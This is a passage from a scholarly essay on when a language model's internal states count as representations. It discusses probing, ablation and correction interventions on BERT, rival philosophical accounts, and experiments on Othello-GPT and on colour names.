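- Misrepresentation: an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The task comes with a measure of how good each output is. Harding needs this measure to say whether an intervention has made an output better or worse.

### What a probe's loss shows about information

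A probe takes an activation vector and gives a probability for each value of the property, here "singular" and "plural". Researchers train it on labelled sentences and test it on different ones. They score it by its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, averaged over the test sentences. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.87 has a loss of about 0.2 bits.

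Harding wants to know the mutual information between the property Z and the activation vector h, which is the amount by which learning h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

H(Z) is the entropy of the property, or the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the vector. H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly for a large model, but the probe's expected loss is never smaller. The loss equals H(Z|h) plus the average divergence of the probe's predictions from the best possible ones, and a divergence can't be negative. Therefore

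I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half the subjects are singular and half are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. With a loss of 0.2 bits, the activation vectors carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number, out of a possible 1.

We learn much less from a high probe loss than from a low one. If the loss is 1 bit, we can conclude only that the vectors contain at least zero bits of information about number, which is always true. They may contain none, or the probe may have been too simple or had too little training data to find it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, add that comparisons between properties are risky for the same reason. If number is easier to decode than tense, the probe may have missed more of the information about tense.

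The information criterion is also very easy to meet if any probe is allowed. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result that, under a weak assumption, activation vectors hold as much information as the original sentences, so a powerful enough probe could compute the grammar from the activations itself. One safeguard is to give each word a random label and train a probe of the same design on those labels. A probe can predict random labels only by memorising them, so success is a reason to distrust that design.

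Simple probes give more informative results. Lasri and colleagues trained linear probes on BERT at the position of a masked verb. Before the first layer, this position contains no information about the verb's number, because the mask is the same whatever word it hides. By the middle layers, the probes could recover nearly all of that information, so BERT must have moved it there from elsewhere in the sentence.

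A single vector carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, and Harding measures this information by how certain a given probe's prediction is. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.99, the vector is highly informative relative to that probe even if the subject is singular. The measure has to ignore correctness because a vector can misrepresent something only if it can carry a definite but false message.

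### Removing information and leaving the rest alone

To test for use, Harding asks whether the output would get worse if the vector carried less information about number but were otherwise the same. If it would, the system was using the information. The intervention that reduces this information must meet two conditions. Let a(h) be the vector after the intervention and g be a probe.

The ablate condition is that the probe becomes less certain about the property:

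H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))

The probe's uncertainty can rise without its probabilities reaching 50/50. If its probability for "singular" falls from 0.99 to 0.7, for example, its uncertainty rises from 0.08 bits to 0.88.

The control condition is that probes for every other property Y go on predicting nearly the same thing:

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If a probe assigned the correct parse of the sentence a probability of 0.9 before the intervention and 0.88 after it, and the rest to one alternative, the divergence is about 0.003 bits. If the probability instead fell to 0.2, the divergence is about 1.65 bits.

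Harding uses the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us" to explain the need for control. BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose a researcher thinks that BERT represents both the number of each noun and how the parts of the sentence fit together. The researcher reduces the information about number and predicts that BERT will now find "waves" and "wave" about equally likely, and it does. But if the intervention also scrambled the parse, BERT may have lost track of which noun was the subject while still representing "man" as singular and "children" as plural. In that case, the prediction came true for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis.

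This can happen even if number and sentence structure are statistically unrelated, because the same activation vector can carry both. Correlation between properties is a separate problem, though it makes this one worse.

Harding also requires the output to get worse "in an expected way", a clause she owes to an anonymous referee. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and compare two possible results of an intervention on number:

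| | is | are | was | were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Number is lost | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Tense has changed | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% |

The fall from 99/1 to 50/50 supports the claim that the model was using information about number. The shift to "was" and "were" doesn't support this claim, even if the past tense is wrong in context and lowers the model's score just as much, because the singular is still 99 times as probable as the plural. The model evidently still has the information that the researcher meant to remove. Harding would take this as a sign that the intervention broke the control condition.

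The clause resembles Cao's demand for intelligible changes, but Harding connects it to particular inputs. In "The man with the children vanished", the verb has the same form whether its subject is singular or plural, so an intervention on number should not change the prediction. If the prediction does change, the intervention has altered something else. A researcher can therefore use such sentences to check for side effects without thinking of every property the intervention might disturb.

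The control condition is an ideal, because nobody can train a probe for every other property. Harding suggests controlling for any property that appears in a plausible explanation of the behaviour, which takes little compute because extra probes don't require running the model again. She also suggests preferring the smallest change that works and comparing its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. Meeting the condition is therefore a matter of degree, and so is the support an experiment gives to a claim about representation.

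### Why probes stand in for the later layers

The ablate condition uses a probe to test whether the information is lost to the later layers. We know exactly what operations those layers perform on the vector, but not how they extract grammatical number, because they process many properties at once and never compute anything as explicit as a probability for "plural". If the model contained a probe followed by further layers, a researcher could change the probe's prediction directly. Since it doesn't, Harding uses external probes as stand-ins for the ways the later layers might decode the property.

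An intervention might make one probe fail while the later layers still extract grammatical number in some other way, and a researcher relying on that probe would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that information. Harding therefore requires the ablate and control conditions to hold for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. Researchers can approximate this by training several probes and treating them as a sample of all such probes.

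To be plausible, a stand-in has to resemble what the later layers could be doing. Harding offers two constraints, both of which evidence could overturn:

- Linearity: the probe applies a single matrix to the vector and turns the result into probabilities.
- Size: no smaller probe of the same kind does at least as well.

Yetman defends small, linear probes by comparing them to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a clever friend can follow the clues, you may still get stuck, but if a child can follow them, you surely can too. In the same way, if a simple probe can extract number, so can the rest of a transformer. This is a good argument that the later layers *could* use the information, but it doesn't show that they extract it the way the probe does, which is what using the probe as a stand-in for them is meant to show.

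Pohl and colleagues are sceptical of assuming that a neural code is simple. Deep networks can compute complicated functions, and they think researchers have to find out by experiment how complex the code is. They also think a decoder may be as complex as the data allow if it only measures how much information is present, but that its form is itself a hypothesis if it models how the rest of the brain reads that information. Harding similarly holds that a low-rank linear probe may be useful for finding the layers where a property is easiest to extract, even if later layers read that property nonlinearly.

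The evidence that BERT represents grammatical number linearly is mixed. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that manipulating a linear encoding of the subject's number has predictable effects on the verb. This encoding starts at the subject's position and has moved to the verb's by the last layer. However, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, found that interventions based on nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and a linear method was best only in the last three. They changed only the vector at the masked verb, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a researcher who adopts the linearity constraint for a middle layer should at least check what happens without it.

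### Iterative null space projection

The best-known method for removing a property is iterative null space projection. A researcher trains a linear probe for number, whose weights form a direction θ, and then removes the part of every activation vector that lies along θ:

h′ = h − θ(θ·h)/‖θ‖²

The probe now performs no better than chance. But a new probe may be able to decode number from a different direction, so the researcher trains one on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds.

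Harding regards this as an approximation to the ablate intervention and makes two criticisms. The method considers only linear probes, so nonlinear probes can still recover the property afterwards. It also does nothing to protect other properties. For example, suppose activation vectors have two dimensions. A number probe uses the direction (1, 0), with positive readings for plural, and a tense probe uses (0.6, 0.8), with positive readings for present. The activation vector is (3, −1).

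| Activation vector | Reading for number | Reading for tense |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, −1) | 3 | 1 |
| After projection: (0, −1) | 0 | −0.8 |
| A different change: (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |

Projection removes number, but because the two directions overlap, it also changes the tense from present to past. The model might then give "was" and "were" similar probabilities. This damage was avoidable, as the last row shows: a slightly longer move removes number and leaves tense unchanged. Removing number is also more than the test requires, because the ablate condition only requires the probe to become less certain. A real model may well represent more properties than it has dimensions, which makes some overlap inevitable.

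Lasri and colleagues used the method on BERT, and some of their results bear on whether it does too much damage. Removing number from the subject noun made BERT worse at agreement when they intervened in the first eight layers. Removing it from the masked verb made BERT worse only in the last few layers. But removing the noun directions from the masked verb, or the verb directions from the noun, hardly changed performance. If projection damaged the vectors indiscriminately, removing the wrong directions should have hurt performance too. The result also shows that BERT encodes the number of nouns and the number of verbs in separate subspaces, so a probe trained on nouns is a poor substitute for whatever part of BERT uses number at the verb.

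Canby and colleagues measured the side effects of interventions directly. After each intervention on the subject's number, they used separately trained probes to measure two things. Completeness is how thoroughly the intervention worked, and selectivity is how well it left unchanged the number of another noun next to the verb. Both scores run from 0 to 1. In BERT's last layer, iterative null space projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity.

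These figures support Harding's worry that removal leaves information behind more than her worry that it damages other information. The method leaves its own probes unable to detect number, yet independent probes could still distinguish singular from plural much of the time. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* likewise reports that probes on later layers can often recover a property that researchers removed from an earlier one. However, Canby and colleagues checked only one other property, so the selectivity score doesn't measure effects on tense or parsing. They also offer an explanation for the low completeness that would apply to any removal method. Every English noun has a grammatical number, so the independent probes were never trained on vectors like the ones they had to classify.

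### Correcting "waltzes"

A state that carries no information about a property fails to represent it, but doesn't misrepresent it. Misrepresentation requires that activation vectors generally carry information about the property, and that a particular vector lead the later layers to treat the input as having a value it doesn't have. For example, BERT misrepresents "waltzes" in "John danced waltzes across the room" as a verb only if its activation vectors generally distinguish nouns from verbs and the vector at "waltzes" leads the later layers to treat the word as a verb.

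Harding tests for this with an intervention that changes the property instead of removing it. Let q be the probabilities the researcher wants the probes to give. An intervention meets the modify condition if it brings every plausible probe closer to q:

D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(a(h))) < D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(h))

If an intervention also meets the control condition, it is a modify intervention. If q is true of the input, Harding calls it a correct intervention ("correct" is a verb here). The vector misrepresents the property if correcting it improves the output, again in an expected way.

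For "waltzes", the true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1. Suppose the probes give "noun" 0.1 and "verb" 0.9, which diverges from the true distribution by 3.3 bits. The researcher changes the vector until the probes give "noun" 0.8, which reduces the divergence to 0.3 bits, and checks that they still classify "danced" as a verb and "waltzes" as plural. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the explanation has passed the test for this vector. If the probes gave "noun" a high probability before the intervention, this vector doesn't contain the mistake, and the researcher has to look at another layer or position.

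This is an improvement on patching in the vector for "waltzes" from "John composed waltzes in the room". As Harding points out, a researcher who does that has to assume that BERT represents "waltzes" correctly in that sentence, and that the two vectors represent everything else in the same way. The sentences don't guarantee either assumption. Patching shows what BERT would have done if its state had been the one from a different sentence, whereas an explanation by misrepresentation is a claim about what BERT would have done if it had represented this word correctly.

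Two existing methods come close to a modify intervention. AlterRep finds the same directions as iterative null space projection, but moves the vector to the other side of each probe's dividing line instead of removing its components along those directions. Gradient-based methods make many small changes to the vector, or one larger one, in the direction that most improves the probe's prediction of the chosen value. In Canby and colleagues' tests on BERT's last layer, AlterRep had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72, and BERT's accuracy on agreement fell from 98.6 per cent to almost zero. If the intervention had only removed the information about number, BERT would still have been right about half the time, so this result is good evidence that BERT was using the opposite value. The gradient-based methods scored 0.73 to 0.89 for completeness but only 0.37 to 0.40 for selectivity.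 Harding had suggested remedying this by adding a penalty whenever the predictions of probes for other properties change.

The control condition also helps with "The key to the cabinets", where the model wrongly chose "are". Reversing the number direction did not settle whether that direction represented the number of the subject or of the nearest noun. Harding's test requires an intervention that changes the output of the probes for the subject's number but not of those for the nearest noun's. If this is possible and the model's choice of verb improves, the vector misrepresented the subject's number. If no intervention can separate the two properties, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the vector represents.

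### Yetman's conditions

Yetman gives four conditions. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: the system can exploit that information.
- Behaviour: exploiting it enables the system's robust z-related behaviour.
- Role: R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

"Feature" here means whatever R represents, which could be a property, an object or a proposition. Yetman holds that the conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

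The information condition is nearly the same as Harding's, although any amount above zero meets it. The exploitability condition rules out a map of Toronto that someone can use only to soak up milk. The behaviour and role conditions together are roughly equivalent to Harding's use criterion, and Yetman also tests them by intervening. If R carries information about parts of speech, removing it should make the model worse at telling nouns from verbs. If the model instead gets worse at telling dogs from horses, R doesn't represent parts of speech in that context.

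Behaviour is "robust" if it survives small changes in the circumstances. Yetman thinks that representations typically make robust behaviour possible, but denies that we can infer a representation from behaviour alone. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school, and she has never driven there from where she is. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right whenever she could out of habit, in a town where this happens to work. She could also have a good map and still fail to collect them because of roadworks. So we have to look inside the system, as Harding also does.

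### Whether representation is relative to a task

Harding's criteria apply to a pattern of activations in a task, so they support only task-specific claims, such as "BERT represents the number of the subject when choosing verbs". Yetman objects that this gives up much of what makes representations explanatory. Owning a map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. If we said only that they had a representation for that one trip, we would need to posit a new representation for every other trip.

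Harding could reply that a task is just a set of inputs with a measure of success, so a researcher can choose a broad one. A task could include all trips within Toronto, or all sentences in which number matters to verbs, pronouns or the answers to questions. She does rule out testing the state on verbs and then claiming that it explains the pronouns. This restriction is sensible, since Lasri and colleagues found that even nouns and verbs in the same sentences have separate encodings of number.

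Yetman's notion of robustness also depends on the task. BERT sometimes judges whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether they share words. This works well on common test sets and badly on sets designed to defeat it. Yetman accepts that whether BERT's behaviour is robust therefore depends partly on which task and environment we want to explain, but replies that every explanation depends on context to some extent. This concession brings Yetman's position close to Harding's, which is a better guide to what an experiment has shown. Yetman's is a better guide to what people hope to learn from several experiments.

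Another reason Harding stipulates the task is to avoid the dispute over whether a language model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. The drawback is that the standard of success then comes from the researcher. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, takes the standard from training instead, since we know exactly which function an image classifier was trained to optimise. It is harder to take the standard from training for language models. BERT learned to fill in masked words before anyone trained it to judge grammar, and people ask models like GPT-3 to do many things that no one specifically trained them to do.

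### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding includes a condition about misrepresentation because she wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman has no such condition and thinks this link is too loose to support one, since success also depends on how the system uses the representation. The accurate map read with a reversed compass showed that accurate representation can lead to failure. Inaccurate representation can also lead to success. Suppose a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who uses only the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map.

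Harding could say that, for the task of driving on highways, the map is accurate in every respect that matters. Yetman anticipates this reply and rejects it because it makes accuracy relative to a task. A better reply is that Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and both of Yetman's maps meet it. We can call the highway map mostly inaccurate only because it can be wrong about a street, even one where nobody drives. Harding already allows that accuracy and success don't always go together when she writes that misrepresentation will "typically – though not always" make performance worse. Yetman's examples show this, but they don't show that something could be a map without being able to be wrong.

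Yetman also mentions knowledge, which is a representational state but can't be false, because a false belief isn't knowledge. One can answer that the belief could have been false, and then we wouldn't have called it knowledge. Harding's criterion is about vehicles, and the vehicle, here the belief, can still be in error.

Yetman's best reply is that a separate condition may be unnecessary. Information in this sense is statistical, so a state can carry it and still sometimes have the wrong value. If the state also guides behaviour concerning z, we can already say that it is wrong when the subject is singular but the state has the value it usually has for plural subjects. This works well as long as z is a property of the text that doesn't depend on what the model does, but it fails for some other choices of z.

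### Ramsey's charge of triviality

Ramsey complained in 2017 that any causal intermediary now counts as a representation. Yetman thinks this is a fair criticism of machine learning and wants the four conditions to avoid it. A useful test of both accounts is therefore whether they exclude some intermediaries that shouldn't count.

The information and use conditions each exclude many internal states. The constants that a layer adds to its output affect everything the model does, but they are the same for every input and so carry no information about any particular input. A map carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but nobody's route depends on the ink, and Yetman concludes that the map doesn't represent it. Similarly, a probe may recover a sentence's length from an activation vector even though the length has no bearing on the verb. If removing that information doesn't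 change the model's choice of verb, the vector fails Harding's use criterion for the task of choosing the verb.

The accounts do less well with simple detectors. Poldrack mentions the beta cells of the pancreas, which respond reliably to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, though few philosophers would say that they represent it as brains represent the contents of thought. Beta cells carry information about blood sugar, and the body uses it to regulate insulin. If a cell fired when blood sugar was low, correcting it would improve that regulation. The arms of van Gelder's steam governor meet the same conditions, since their angle carries information about the engine's speed and controls the valve, and a rusty joint could hold them at the wrong angle. Yet van Gelder argued that the governor works without representing anything. Harding can answer that her criteria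 are only building blocks for a theory. Yetman calls the four conditions sufficient, so he must either accept that beta cells represent blood sugar or explain why releasing insulin isn't behaviour in the relevant sense.

Poldrack would add two requirements. The structure of the representations should match the structure of what they represent, and a representation should still be able to play its role when its usual cause is absent. For example, stimulating neurons in a mouse's visual cortex can make it behave as though it saw something that isn't there. A modify intervention shows that a language model meets this second requirement if the later layers act on "plural" when the text contains no plural noun. But a stimulated beta cell would presumably also release insulin, so only the structural requirement is likely to exclude it.

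One can also trivialise the notion of representation by choosing the property to fit the state. One example is the property of being a sentence for which this model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". The vectors in the last layer carry almost complete information about this property, the model's choice of verb depends on them, and they belong to the mechanism that produces the choice. By Yetman's conditions they represent the model's upcoming output, and the last-layer vectors of any network would likewise represent its outputs. Harding's third criterion, that misrepresentation must be possible, blocks this. The model's own probabilities determine whether a sentence has the property, so correcting a vector towards the truth could never turn a wrong verb into a right one, and misrepresentation would never occur in the model's ordinary operation. This is a stronger reason for requiring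 the possibility of error than the link with success and failure that Yetman criticises.

In the induction head example, the previous-token head's vector carries information that the induction head uses. If that information came from the wrong position on some input, correcting the vector would restore the right completion. The vector therefore qualifies as a representation of the previous token on both accounts. But the sceptic's three-sentence explanation of the same mechanism, which doesn't mention content, is still just as good. Egan could likewise accept every result of Harding's tests as a fact about covariation and causes. We can use the conditions to judge when a representational claim is well supported compared with other representational claims, but not whether we need to make such claims at all.

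### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Neuroscientists also have to decide when the evidence for a representation is good, and Pohl and colleagues sort that evidence into four kinds. Let r be a neural response, s the feature it may represent, and n some other feature.

| Dimension | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How well can one infer s from r? | I(s;r) / H(s) |
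| Specificity | How much of the variation in r does s account for? | I(s;r) / H(r) |
| Invariance | With s held fixed, does r still vary with n? | 1 − I(n;r\|s) / H(r\|s) |
| Functionality | Do later processes use what r carries about s? | Interventions on r |

Sensitivity is Harding's information criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example with 1 bit of entropy and a loss of 0.2 bits, sensitivity is at least 0.8. Functionality corresponds to use. In a 2024 abstract of *Use and usability*, Lange, Baker and colleagues instead ask whether a state's content is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether anything downstream uses it. A usable format is close to what Yetman calls exploitability.

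None of Harding's criteria corresponds to specificity. Suppose we sort the component along the number direction into eight equally common ranges, so that its entropy is 3 bits. If it carries 0.8 bits about number, its specificity is only 0.8/3, or about 0.27, and most of its variation must come from something else. The rest might be harmless noise, or "number" might be a poor label for a direction that mainly tracks another property. Harding's tests could miss this, because a vector can carry information about number that the model uses and still carry a lot of other information.

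Invariance is a condition on the state itself, unlike the control condition, which concerns the researcher's intervention. A researcher could measure it for the number direction by holding the subject's number fixed and checking whether the component along that direction still changes with the number of the nearest noun. Neuroscientists have argued for years about a similar case. Activity in the parietal cortex varies with how many items a person sees, but in some experiments it also varies with the size of the items, so the region may represent a mixture of the two. It may also represent number alone only when the task calls for it, which would support Harding's view that representation is relative to tasks.

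All four measures depend on which features the researcher thinks to include. Pohl and colleagues give the example of looking for a response to ripeness using apples that are red when ripe. A response to colour will look like a response to ripeness until someone tests it with apples that are ripe and green. Leaving out a feature can also hide a representation. In the Othello network, one direction registers whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. If each player is equally likely to be about to move whatever the colour of the disc, the reading has no sensitivity to colour. But the reading and the player whose turn it is together determine the colour exactly. Pohl and colleagues work through an abstract case with this structure and conclude that the state represents the combination of the two features and neither alone.

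## Experiments that test whether models use what they encode

According to the look-up table hypothesis, a language model stores an output for each input during training and retrieves its answers instead of working them out. Such a model could give correct outputs without representing anything. Yetman regards this hypothesis as the only serious rival to explaining language models by their representations.

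The hypothesis that a language model works from a stored table is somewhat plausible, because a table can reproduce any finite function and language models have billions of parameters in which to store one. The one-layer model that completed "keep … in" came close to being a table of skip-trigrams. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training text. Yetman points out that this can mean two things. It may mean only that the model combines words according to how they occur together in text, which describes the model's task and which nobody disputes, or it may mean that the model draws its outputs from a stored table, which is a claim about how it performs the task.

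This claim about the method can be tested on inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A model that relied on a table should fail on them, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

### Fuzzy tables and compression

A defender of the hypothesis can avoid that prediction by making the table fuzzy. Yetman's example is a translator that sorts English words by the pairs of letters in them. It has an entry that translates "kitten" as *chaton*, but no entry for "kitty". It still translates "kitty" as *chaton*, because both words contain "ki", "it" and "tt". Some critics think that language models handle new inputs by approximate retrieval of this kind.

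Yetman replies that a fuzzy table is no alternative to representation, because the translator compares each word with stored representations of letter pairs. This shows that the translator has representations, but they are of spelling, so if it has no entry for "kitchen" it may well translate that as *chaton* too. A language model that worked like this would have representations, but not the ones researchers attribute to it when they say it took "waltzes" for a verb. The fuzzy table is therefore still a rival account of what the model represents, though not of whether it represents anything.

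The writer Ted Chiang raised another objection in 2023, when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. On this view, the model stores a compressed approximation of its training text, and its outputs seem original only because it can't reproduce the text exactly. Yetman answers that compression may be how models come to have representations. The best predictor of some data is also its best compressor, and it has to exploit regularities in the data. This is right, but it doesn't show which regularities a given model has found.

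### Othello-GPT

Othello suits these experiments because one obvious way to predict which moves are legal is to work out the state of the board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A square can change colour many times in a game, and a list of moves does not record the colours.

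Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each playable square was a token, such as "C4". They gave the model no rules, no board and no indication that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for an untrained network.

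To rule out memorisation, they retrained the model on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. Tested on ordinary games, it was still right 99.98 per cent of the time. Yetman concludes that the model can't have been using a table, since the table would have had no entries for the missing games. The ordinary test supports the same conclusion, because there are more than 24 million legal ways to play the first ten moves, more than the number of training games.

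Yetman goes slightly too far in saying that the model had never seen many of the board positions. Li and colleagues withheld sequences of moves, and as they note, different sequences can lead to the same position, so the model may have seen those positions before. But even if the model used a table of the legal moves for each position, it would have to work out the position before it could look anything up.

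They therefore looked for the board in the model's activations. For each square, they trained a small nonlinear probe to classify it as black, white or empty. These probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, while linear probes never got below 20 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself from information about the moves. But the same kind of probe had an error rate above 25 per cent on an untrained network, so the trained model must have done most of the computation.

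The researchers then edited the board by choosing one square in a position and adjusting the last activation vector until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, since those layers would otherwise bring back information from the unedited board. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustments.

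In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board. The average in these cases was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is strong evidence against both kinds of table, because no game in the training data leads to such a board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to an animal that calls out legal moves in your game. If you found two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matched your board, you would infer that the animal was using them to keep track of the game. Editing the activations is like swapping one of the seeds and hearing the calls change to match.

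The linear code for whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" made these edits much simpler. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reached over 99 per cent accuracy with linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". They flipped a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which led to 0.10 errors on average. Erasing a disc the same way led to 0.02 errors.

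Nanda and colleagues also explained part of how the model computes the board. A square outside the centre is empty unless somebody has played there. Attention heads in the first layer copy each played move to later positions, and the vector they add points almost directly away from the "empty" direction for that square. Some heads attend only to one player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a code based on "mine" and "yours".

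In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they too had learned more than how to play Othello.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can't follow a game by updating the board after each move, as a person would. Only later layers can use a board computed at an earlier position, so each update would need at least one more layer. A game has up to 60 moves, and the model has only eight layers.

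*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model seems to rely on many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. For example, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the early layers push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule makes mistakes because it also applies when B4 or C4 was "mine", and the model then takes more layers to reach the right answer.

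The model predicts moves in a similar way. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. They thought the whole algorithm was most likely a collection of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that the model had also learned a single compact algorithm.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes each neuron by a decision tree with at most four questions in a row, such as whether a certain square is empty. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activity. The model remained accurate when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees.

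They also removed the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the probability of the move to below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8 per cent where a different pattern did. The difference supports their account of what the neurons do, but the small effect suggests that the model has other ways of finding the same moves.

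### Whether local rules can represent a board

A model that uses "a bag of heuristics" could still represent the board, just as someone who adds up a bill with mental shortcuts still gets a total. The early rules take moves as input and produce a code for the state of each square. Describing them explains how the model arrives at the code, but not whether the code represents anything.

The later rules take the state of the squares as their input. Singh and colleagues found that their decision trees worked about as well with readings from the model's encoding of the board as with the true board. For these neurons, the rules are therefore good evidence that the model uses this encoding.

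The rule about A4 also gives a clearer case of misrepresentation than the earlier examples. When it misfires, the code for B4 has the value that normally goes with "yours", although the disc is "mine", and later layers correct it. The model's rare illegal moves may come from errors like this that it fails to correct, and Lin and colleagues suggested studying those moves. Harding's test would be to find a square that the model encodes wrongly before an illegal move, correct the encoding, and see whether the move becomes legal.

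A sceptic can again try to describe the mechanism without mentioning content. This took three sentences for the induction head. For Othello-GPT, the sceptic has to say what function of the moves the code for B4 computes, and the only short answer is that it computes the state of B4 under the rules of Othello. Any short program for this function would itself keep track of the board. Harding's reason for a representational reading is that no comparably clear alternative exists, and this applies to Othello-GPT even though it failed for the induction head.

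Some evidence suggests that the model relies on the board less than this implies. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the model's representation of the board in end games still changed its predictions to match, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

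Othello-GPT also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (David Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability the model assigns to illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. This is consistent with the figure of 99.99 per cent, which counts only the model's top choice.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) present a more serious challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a small sample of labelled games, and checked how it labelled other games. If the model uses the board position when it learns a new task, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello did this about 70 per cent of the time, no more often than an untrained one. It was also more likely than the untrained one to give different positions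 the same label, especially if they had the same legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models recover only enough of the board to work out the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this tendency to the part of the training signal that rewards features useful for the next prediction.

This experiment doesn't refute the earlier ones, because it tests what a model uses when it learns a new task. The layers that choose legal moves could still depend on the code for every square. But the result poses a problem for Yetman, who argued that attributing a map to someone should explain all their trips through the city. If Othello-GPT had a map of the board in that sense, it should easily learn other facts about the board. The results fit better with Harding's narrower kind of claim, that the model represents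 the state of each square when predicting legal moves.

The training data also matter. Li and colleagues trained another model on a much smaller set of championship games, and its top-ranked move was illegal about 5 per cent of the time. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that this model could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same position. A model can therefore choose a legal move most of the time without treating identical positions alike.

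A model could encode the state of each of the 64 squares accurately without encoding how the squares relate to one another on a board. Li's group found signs that the model encodes some of this structure, since the vectors for neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, in a distorted version of the grid. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for a code in which squares and colours are separate parts that combine. Such a code would be closer to the structural match that Poldrack requires of a representation.

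Networks don't always rely on simple heuristics alone. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela internally represents good future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions.

### Changing the labels and keeping the structure

Yetman's other case against look-up tables is an older experiment with colours. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a pretrained GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, such as [255, 165, 0] for orange. They took the examples from one part of the spectrum and asked about colours from another. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time.

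The model could have remembered these pairs from its training text, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space. This gave every name a different code but kept the distances and directions between colours the same. The model scored 36 per cent. When they destroyed this structure by shuffling the pairs at random, it scored 13 per cent, which Yetman treats as chance.

A table of memorised pairs can't explain why rotation made no difference while shuffling lowered the scores so much. But the test measured only the model's answers, and by Yetman's own standard, answers alone can't show that the model has a representation. The scores are also low, partly because only the exact name counted as correct, so "wine" would be marked wrong for "dark red".

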